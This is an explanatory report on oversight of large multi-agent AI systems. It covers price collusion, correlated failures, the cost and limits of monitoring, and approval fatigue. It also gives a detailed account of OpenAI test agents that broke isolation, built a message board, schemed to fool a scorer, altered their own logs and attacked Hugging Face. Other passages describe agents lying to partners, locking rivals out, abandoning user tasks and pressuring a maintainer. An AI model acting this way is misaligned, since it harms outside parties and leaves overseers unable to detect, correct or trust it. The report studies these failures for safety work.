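*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined fifteen risks that arise in groups and found less regular collusion. Three sellers with a cost of 10 traded for ten rounds and could message one another. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or above. By this measure, the sellers colluded in one of five runs with plain instructions, in none of five when the instructions recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five when the instructions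 also gave them a patient, reward-seeking personality. With so few runs, chance could explain much of the difference.

In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking often is a reasonable way for one agent to get a place, but it blocks the queue when every agent does it.

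Anthropic also told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction. They undid and blocked each other's work and disguised what they were doing, and in many runs one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. Unlike the price matching, this misconduct could have been found by reading a single agent's log. But it arose because three orders, each harmless on its own, contradicted one another.

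The outcome of the conflict depended greatly on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, and 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. But in several runs the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. Agents may therefore agree to a truce that their principals would not have accepted.

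Huang and colleagues report how often various other failures occurred:

| Failure | Circumstances | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gave its partner false information | The agent had a personal score as well as a team score | 8 of 8 runs |
| A summarising agent accepted a false news story | Seven of ten agents relied on fast, popular sources | 6 of 10 runs |
| A team chose the wrong medical treatment | Instructions described a mistaken adviser as highly experienced | 10 of 10 runs, and 0 of 10 without that description |
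| A team left a necessary job unassigned | Two of the three jobs paid badly for the time they took | 3 of 3 runs |
| Agents acted on an ambiguous request without asking what it meant | They worked in a chain, each with its own role | 12 of 12 runs, and none when the model worked alone |

The last row comes closest to a direct comparison between an agent and a group, because the model, GPT-4o, asked for clarification when it worked alone. But the agents in the chain had role instructions that the single agent lacked, which may have caused some of the change. In the first row, comparing the agent's messages with the information it held would reveal the fault, so this was an individual failure that the group setting encouraged. The study used older models in situations designed to provoke trouble, so its frequencies are weak evidence of how often these failures occur in ordinary use. They do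 show that a small change, such as one sentence about an adviser's experience, can raise a group's failure rate from 0% to 100%.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Agents can also make the same mistake at the same time without influencing one another, because they share a model, instructions or surroundings. This is called a correlated failure. Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents and each fails on 1 per cent of days, so that an average of 10 fail each day. If the failures are independent, the daily number stays near 10 and very rarely exceeds 20. If the agents are identical and face identical situations, all 1,000 fail together on 1 per cent of days and none fail on the rest.

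If ten of a firm's 1,000 agents fail, the other 990 can take over their work, but if all 1,000 fail, none are left to do so. Identical agents are also worse at catching each other's errors. If an agent and its reviewer are each wrong once in 100 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. An identical reviewer in the same situation makes the same error, so both will be wrong once in 100 cases and the review will catch no errors.

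Real agents fall between these extremes, but Anthropic found that copies of a model can behave very similarly. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a writing workshop, several agents gave their first story the same unusual title, although nobody had suggested a subject. When agents repeatedly played a game that rewards cooperation but gives each player an incentive to cheat, they all cheated at the same time and lowered their total reward. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and not all of them are copies of Claude.

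Anderson is more worried, because many agents may read the same website or work on the same code. If something there leads one agent to misbehave, it could affect all of them at once. Contact between agents can make this worse. During an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, one agent justified continuing by noting that its peers were doing the same. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors use a different model from the agents they watch, preferably one from another model family.

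Similarity among agents does help an overseer in one way. If every copy shares a flaw, a test that reproduces the right situation can reveal it in a single copy, and one correction can fix them all.

### Do newer models coordinate better?

Agents that behave well alone often behave badly as a group, but the smaller ethics gaps with Opus 4.5 and the truces between Mythos 5 agents suggest that newer models do better. Anthropic also found that newer models are better at noticing when one of their sources is lying. In another experiment, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 runs, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so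 even the best groups did not always use what their members knew.

Such progress can depend on particular training choices and may not last. Anderson recounts that Claude began to lie and form illegal cartels in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left the relevant training out of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic concludes that more capable models can take drastic action sooner. It reports that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before they agreed to a truce. Some of the harm in these experiments came from agents coordinating well. The sellers that agreed on minimum prices within three rounds cooperated easily, but at their customers' expense.

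## Why can't every interaction be monitored?

A firm can't watch everything its agents do, even when it has no way to prove or test in advance that they will behave well as a group. Every check costs money, people can review only so much before they stop paying attention, and some interactions leave no record that the firm can read. A larger budget helps with the cost and partly with the limits on human review, but it doesn't give the firm access to other companies' records. A furniture maker, for example, can't buy access to a sawmill's private logs.

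### One day of alerts

Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, and 100 of those million actions breach a norm. A monitor reads every action, catches 95 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the acceptable actions. It raises 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 91 hours, or a full working day for eleven or twelve people.

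Only about one alert in twelve points to a real breach, because acceptable actions outnumber breaches by almost 10,000 to one. If the agents committed only ten breaches a day, reviewers would still have about 1,000 false alerts to check, and fewer than one alert in 100 would point to a real breach.

At least one working monitor has higher error rates than this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that decides whether to block an action before it happens. A fast first stage answers yes or no, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions, and missed breaches on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With those error rates, the hypothetical day would look like this if a person checked every alert:

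| Monitor | Breaches caught | False alerts | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical monitor | 95 | about 1,000 | 91 |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 93 | about 85,000 | 7,090 |
| Anthropic's two stages together | 83 | about 4,000 | 340 |

The second stage removes about 81,000 false alerts but misses ten more breaches. The figures for missed breaches are rough because there were only 52 cases.

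Anthropic avoids most of this review by returning a blocked action to the agent with a reason. The agent usually finds another way to do its task, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. After a false alert, the agent just has to try again. This works for actions that a monitor can stop in time. If the furniture maker discovers afterwards that a price has leaked, someone still has to investigate and deal with the sawmill.

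### Searching for harmful combinations

The review load in this example grows in proportion to activity. With 10,000 agents working at the same rate, there would be about 10,950 alerts and 912 hours of review a day. The agents would also be doing ten times as much work, so the review time per action would stay the same.

The work of searching for harmful combinations of actions grows much faster than the number of actions. A million actions a day form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and ten million form 100 times as many. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the pairs from a million actions, it would raise 500 million false alerts a day. To limit these to 1,000, it could wrongly flag only one in every 500 million pairs. Detecting some harms, such as the identification of the sawmill worker from three separate facts, would require searching about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples.

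A firm that knows what it is looking for can avoid most of these comparisons. To find out whether its agents are making a small mill dependent on its orders, the furniture maker can add up what it buys from each mill, which takes one pass through the records. But someone must first have thought of dependence as a danger. The firm would need the full search only for harms that nobody had anticipated, because it can't write a shortcut for those.

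### Approving every step

A firm could instead require a person to approve each action before it happens. A million actions a day is nearly twelve per second, slightly faster than agents exchanged messages in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. At ten seconds per decision, approving them all would take about 2,800 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 350 people. The agents would also have to wait much of the time.

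People also stop paying attention when requests arrive much more slowly than this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to take a single action. That figure alone proves little, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

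The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the automated alternative. But its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with human approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated monitor. Users chose between human approval and the monitor, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

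Fatigue is only part of the explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action still approved about 40 per cent of the excessive ones, even though 18 requests are unlikely to exhaust anyone.

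Another group in the study set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group did worse, letting through about 60 per cent of the excessive actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

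User review can fail because agents make too many requests, and many requests don't show people what they are agreeing to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 problem reports, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

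A long record of approvals is poor evidence that agents are reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI also wears down the skills overseers need.

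People seem to be more careful when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic, although many of those rejections may concern quality rather than safety. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the firm has to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. Without such a test, a firm may not notice that review has become a formality until something goes wrong.

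### Can AI monitors keep up with AI agents?

If human attention is the bottleneck, a firm can have AI systems do the monitoring and add more of them as it adds agents. AI monitoring is already common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that AI developers use internally.

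AI monitors can outperform tired people. When Anthropic gave its monitor the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, the monitor blocked 89 per cent of them and did no worse in longer sessions. The testers caught only six commands that the monitor missed, so adding a human approver would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

An automated reviewer did less well in Yan's study, letting through about 46 per cent of the excessive actions, slightly more than people who reviewed each action themselves. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, whereas this reviewer had to judge whether spending money or sending information went beyond what the user had asked. Many breaches of an ethical standard require the same kind of judgement, such as a leaked price in an otherwise ordinary email to a sawmill.

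The cost of running an AI monitor depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes, because AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost of a check by multiplying the number of tokens read and the number written by their respective prices, then adding the two amounts. Prices vary about tenfold between models. If the monitor reads each message once, the total cost grows only in proportion to activity.

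*Insights Generator* (2026) lists a price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. If the monitor reads 200 tokens and writes ten for each action, checking a million actions a day would cost $200 for reading and $50 for writing, or $250 in total. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, would cost $1,250. Either is probably less than the wages for 91 hours of human review, so a firm that only wants to check actions one at a time can usually afford a monitor.

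Judging each action in context costs much more. If the small model reread everything an agent had done that day before judging its next action, it would read about 500 times as much text on average and cost about $100,000 a day. A firm can reduce this cost by reusing text the model has already processed or by giving it a summary. Comparing every pair of actions, at 400 tokens read and ten written per pair, would cost about $225 million a day.

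Looking for patterns in a limited set of logs is far cheaper than comparing every pair. *Insights Generator* tested five AI systems that do this, with average costs ranging from about $5 to $44 per analysis. The most expensive system averaged about $17 on one set of logs and $71 on another with longer logs.

AI analysis of agents' behavior is useful only if people can rely on it. The evaluation organisation METR spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on AI analysts to study the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those analysts as "often-unreliable". They produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators took some time to notice some of the analysts' errors and expected that others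 remained.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose logs they were reading, so METR worried that their summaries were too charitable. METR thought better instructions would partly solve these problems, but that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would not have made most of the errors. AI monitors therefore shift some of the burden on human attention but don't remove it, because someone still has to check the summaries against logs that were too long to read in the first place.

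Monitors can also share the blind spots of the agents they watch, a form of correlated failure. METR's AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it. Reid and colleagues warn that even an honest AI judge may agree too readily with the system it evaluates. AI developers are especially exposed to shared blind spots because they often build monitors from their own models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note. The two propose that independent evaluators work inside these companies and test whether the monitors cover every internal use, detect serious misbehaviour and deserve trust.

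Monitoring is also less reliable when agents give work to other agents. In most of the missed breaches that Anthropic examined, its monitor detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Delegation makes this mistake easier because the second agent gets its instructions from the first agent rather than the user, so everything it does can look authorised. Anthropic's monitor therefore checks the task when one agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It also checks the second agent's actions when the work comes back, but by then it can only attach a warning. In a long chain of agents, a firm would need these checks at every handover.

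### What money cannot buy

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an overseer can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The furniture maker has very different amounts of evidence about different interactions:

| Interaction | What the furniture maker can read |
|---|---|
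| Between two of its own agents | Instructions, written reasoning, actions and messages, if it keeps them |
| On a marketplace with shared rules | Its own agents' records, and whatever the marketplace discloses about the others |
| By email with a sawmill's agent | Its own agent's records and the emails |
| Between the agents of two sawmills | Nothing, unless a sawmill shares its records |

Moving an interaction up this table requires more access, which a faster monitor doesn't provide. The sawmills would have to agree to share their records, and they have good reasons to refuse, since the logs contain their costs and other customers' confidential prices. The marketplace operator can see more than any single trader, but not the emails between traders' agents. In *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation therefore seeks to fund research on methods that work when agents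 have several principals and an overseer can observe only part of what they do.

Private channels also make monitoring difficult, even when everyone uses the same platform. Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key, including the company that carries it. If sellers fix prices through encrypted messages, a regulator watching the market may see only that their prices match. Banning encryption would also expose legitimate secrets, such as a sawmill's bid for a contract.

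Owning the whole system doesn't guarantee complete records either. OpenAI ran the agents that METR investigated and shared more than a thousand of their logs. Most of the logs were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some messages had passed through channels outside the main collection.

People may also be unable to understand the records they have. Reid and colleagues point out that the reasoning behind one decision can be spread across several agents, so that no single log explains it. A reviewer at the furniture maker might find an order for oak in one log, the reason for choosing the mill in another and the delivery deadline in a third. Clearer records help. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents attach a short standard form to each handover, stating who is asking whom to do what and why. They also recommend that firms test reviewers by having them reconstruct finished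 jobs.

Such forms don't reveal how an agent reached its decision, so monitors often rely on the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. This text is useful evidence, but it doesn't always match what the model then does, and it may become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text tend to reason better without writing, and further training by trial and error can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

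Even when records are complete and readable, a reviewer can miss a harm that is spread over many logs, each of which looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action.

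## What happened in two systems of about a thousand agents?

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out more than a week later. In November, Anthropic described a run in which 1,000 of its agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem, as it had asked them to. Each system was under singular governance, meaning that one company controlled all of its agents.

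### How the attack began

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking skill by asking an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, which investigated with the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

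ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a gap in the isolation. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started a message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

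The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the permitted way. This led them to put most of their effort into learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it, rather than into following the rule. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents acted as recruiters and persuaded others to run experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. The group could therefore learn from experiments that an agent concerned only with its own score would have had no reason to run.

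The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. The attack began on 11 July, and about 700 agents had joined by that afternoon. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent joined quickly. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They went ahead because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

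A reviewer could have found the misconduct by examining one agent, so this was not a group-level failure in the strict sense. In almost any of the 700 logs, the reviewer would have seen an agent working on an attack against another company. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. The group made the misconduct more effective because agents shared techniques and divided the work. It probably also drew in agents that would have gone less far alone.

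The number of interactions also doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the attack. Nobody had to compare all 719,400 pairs of the 1,200 agents to see what was happening, because a monitor that found the board would have had only one place to look. The board received a message or file about every six seconds on average, roughly a fiftieth of the message rate in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. Reading the messages would still have taken some effort, since METR says they were hard to understand without context.

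### How OpenAI found out

The dates below come from METR and from Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, which summarises OpenAI's own report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents start using unauthorised message boards during training |
| 8 July | An agent starts the main board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
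| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility in public |

Hugging Face had ended the agents' access a week before OpenAI learned that they were its own. The attack had already weakened on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every central coordinator that METR identified. METR could not establish why they stopped, so the stoppage cannot count as a success for oversight. Other agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

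OpenAI had missed earlier opportunities to respond. Anderson recounts that the company cleared the agents' original message board without realising what it was, and that the agents later built another. In its report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Accounts differ on how much monitoring was in place. Anderson writes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled its monitoring systems for these evaluations. METR reports more narrowly that GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking were deliberately off. This is understandable, because the filters would also have blocked a hacking test, but METR thinks they would probably have stopped many of the actions in the attack. Forlini describes the monitoring as inadequate, and the alert of 19 July shows that at least one monitoring tool was running by then. OpenAI has since said that it examines its agents' written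 reasoning, tools and actions more closely.

### What it took to reconstruct the attack

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions, and most were many millions of tokens long. They also had a copy of the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

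AI analysts did most of the reading, though METR considered them often unreliable. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had another AI analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. Still, METR judged that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

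The researchers' understanding changed considerably between visits. They began with about 285 transcripts and received a much larger set on the third visit. They then learned that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, was an agent's name, usually that of the main coordinator. They had thought it referred to a stage of some collective project. Someone trying to assign responsibility after the first visit could have overlooked the most important agent.

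To find out how complete the transcripts were, the researchers took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. About 7 per cent of the transcripts were also partly false, because agents had altered the record of their own actions. Every alteration that METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. An overseer who relies on logs therefore needs to keep them where the agents cannot change them.

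Even this effort left open how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to exclude those questions. Its cost is also a poor guide to the cost of routine monitoring, because the researchers had to piece together an unplanned event from records not organised for that purpose. But the company that owned all the agents cooperated with them, and an investigator of a dispute between several firms might not get that cooperation.

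### A thousand agents and one theorem

Anthropic's agents had a much more orderly assignment, which was to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and 59 intermediate results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. One agent, the lead, divided the work among 999 helpers, which were told to expect assignments from it and to ask it about anything unclear. Apart from this hierarchy, Zhang and colleagues left the agents to organise themselves.

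The task was made easier by the fact that Anthropic's agents had done it before. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the earlier proof, which had 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. For the new run, Zhang and colleagues supplied 47 results from that proof and a one-sentence outline of the approach. The team finished in 28.7 hours with a proof about one-seventh as long. Zhang and colleagues call the run a "toy experiment".

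Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed workspace where it could run programs but not reach the internet. The agents were separated partly for practical reasons. When Zhang and colleagues had earlier put 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

Anthropic's agents could still influence one another through a shared database, where they claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work, and through a shared store of code, where they submitted their proofs. But every request to the database, the code store or the underlying AI model had to pass through one gateway outside the sandboxes. Anthropic provided these channels and knew where they were, whereas OpenAI had tried to prevent contact among its agents and did not know about the channel they made.

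Anthropic also used a classifier to judge whether each command and file edit was acceptable before it ran. A separate monitor later reviewed every action the team had taken. This full review was probably affordable, since a small model could read the team's roughly 2 billion tokens once for about $2,000.

A computer checked the finished proof, which is evidence that the team did its job. But an agent could have broken a rule and still contributed a valid step, so the proof isn't evidence that all 1,000 agents kept to their limits. Checking every command can still miss breaches. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code missed about one in six.

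### Too many differences for a fair comparison

It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic's controls made the difference. They may have, but the two systems differed in almost everything else as well:

| | OpenAI's evaluation | Anthropic's Fermat run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into software | Write a proof that a computer can check |
| Could the agents succeed honestly? | Often not | Yes, as an earlier team had shown |
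| Model | Mostly an unreleased research model | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Contact among agents | Unauthorised | Expected |
| Internet access | Agents obtained it without permission | None |
| Monitoring | Reportedly disabled | A check before each command and edit, and a later review of all actions |

The impossible tasks may have mattered as much as the missing monitors. According to Forlini, 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 per cent of the benchmark. Anthropic's agents had far less reason to cheat, because all their statements had known proofs and a false proof would not have passed the checker. They also did not need to invent a way to ask for help.

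Anthropic's models have misbehaved in settings more like OpenAI's. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. The model also tried to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. Anderson considers these actions less egregious than the attack on Hugging Face, but they make it hard to attribute the orderly Fermat run to the choice of model alone.

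Sandboxes can also have faults. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited. None of these cases compromised an outside system. Anthropic now requires its external testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to keep hacking tests offline by default.

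OpenAI reportedly wasn't trying to monitor its agents, so the attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that monitoring a thousand of them is impossible. Nor does the Fermat run show that Anthropic has solved the problem, because its agents had little motive or opportunity to break the rules. A more informative experiment would give agents some impossible tasks under the Fermat run's controls, plant a known number of breaches, and count how many the monitors caught.

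### Where governance failed and where it held

In OpenAI's system, the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Neither the rule nor the technical barriers that should have kept the agents apart restrained them.

The clearest failure was in detection. Eleven days passed between the first message on the main board and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents, and during that time no one saw or corrected the agents' breaches. This was a loss of ethical control, even though OpenAI owned every agent and every machine they ran on.

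After the alert, OpenAI took only about a day to find evidence that its agents were responsible. But working out which agents had done what, and at whose request, required the METR investigation, and even then the account was incomplete. Some agents may have treated assignments from the board as legitimate instructions. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent contributed to this.

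The victim of the attack cut it off, but too late to prevent the harm. OpenAI later deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, which could stop further attacks by that model but not undo the breach.

In the Fermat run, technical barriers enforced many of the limits that norms would otherwise have had to enforce. An agent without internet access cannot attack another company's website, even if it has been persuaded to try. Detection covered every action, though that doesn't show it was accurate. The classifier examined commands before they ran, so it was possible to correct an action before it caused harm. Anthropic could also have stopped the whole team by closing the gateway that connected the agents to their underlying model.

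The design also made attribution easier, because each agent worked in its own sandbox and on its own branch of the code. If a helper had submitted a bad file, Anthropic could have identified the helper from the branch. Finding out which agents had relied on a misleading note in the shared database would have been harder.

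## Who answers for harm that no single agent caused?

OpenAI owned every agent that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody doubted which company had to answer for the attack. Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies' agents contribute to the harm, because each company may be able to show that its own agents did what they should.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Suppose the furniture maker is planning a range of babies' cots and has told its design agent to keep new products confidential. The design agent therefore asks the timber agent for oak "suitable for indoor furniture". The timber agent orders this from a sawmill's sales agent, which asks a wood-treatment company's agent for the usual indoor finish. That finish is safe on a table but not on a rail that a baby chews, and several babies fall ill.

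Four agents and three principals contributed to the harm. The design agent truthfully described the cot as indoor furniture. The timber agent never learned what the oak was for. The sawmill's agent supplied the grade its customer had ordered, and the treatment company's agent chose a finish that suited the stated use. Each company can truthfully say that its agents followed reasonable instructions, and that another company could have prevented the harm to the babies by asking one more question.

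The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for its results. Thompson argued that individual officials could still be responsible for their part.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the responsibility gap. If a machine learns from experience, its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do, and Matthias argued that it is then unfair to hold either of them responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) contrasts this with Peter Königs's view that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. The case of the cots involves many hands but no responsibility gap, because every agent behaved as its principal expected. A single unpredictable agent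 can create a gap on its own, and a large group of agents can have both problems at once.

### How well can anyone trace a failure?

Attribution is easiest to study when one organisation has all the records. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

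Newer methods and models do much better. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. With the best of three recent models, the method identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of the Who&When cases and the right step in 52.7 per cent.

The same method reached 85.4 and 80.3 per cent on a sample from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a successor with 12,326 failures. These failures are probably easier to trace than most real ones. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so every failure has one known cause. The figure for steps also includes single-agent runs, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out of its own tests because attribution in such runs is "nearly saturated".

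Longer logs make the cause of a failure harder to find. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that runs in Who&When Pro average only 7.5 steps. They collected 50 failures with a median log of 286,000 tokens and asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the cause of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.471 at the first attempt and 0.608 after three more prompts to look for evidence it had not examined. Scores fell as logs grew, and the extra prompts made no difference for the longest third. Most transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face were many times longer than the median log in this study.

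Tracing a failure also depends on what the log contains. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested an automated investigator on 220 failures. Given only the agents' outputs, it identified the right agent in 54 per cent of cases and the right step in 17 per cent. Adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised these figures to 66 and 30 per cent. In the cot example, the messages between companies mention only indoor furniture. The word "cot" and the confidentiality rule appear only in the design agent's input.

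Even experts with complete logs disagree about which step was at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026), three experts annotated 289 runs and disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For instance, one might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code. The paper concludes that benchmarks that accept only one answer understate how well AI investigators perform. That is encouraging for an engineer who wants ideas for repairs, but less so for companies in a dispute, since each can choose a defensible explanation that blames someone else.

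Some disagreements are about duties rather than facts. Under Chen and colleagues' rules, if one agent makes an error and a later agent whose job is to catch it fails to do so, the decisive step is the later agent's. Someone else could reasonably blame the agent that made the error.

A log can show that two things happened together, but not that one caused the other. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) therefore proposes that investigators restore the system to a saved point, change one thing the agent sees and let it continue. For the cots, this would mean adding the word "cot" to the design agent's request and checking whether the treatment company's agent then picks another finish.

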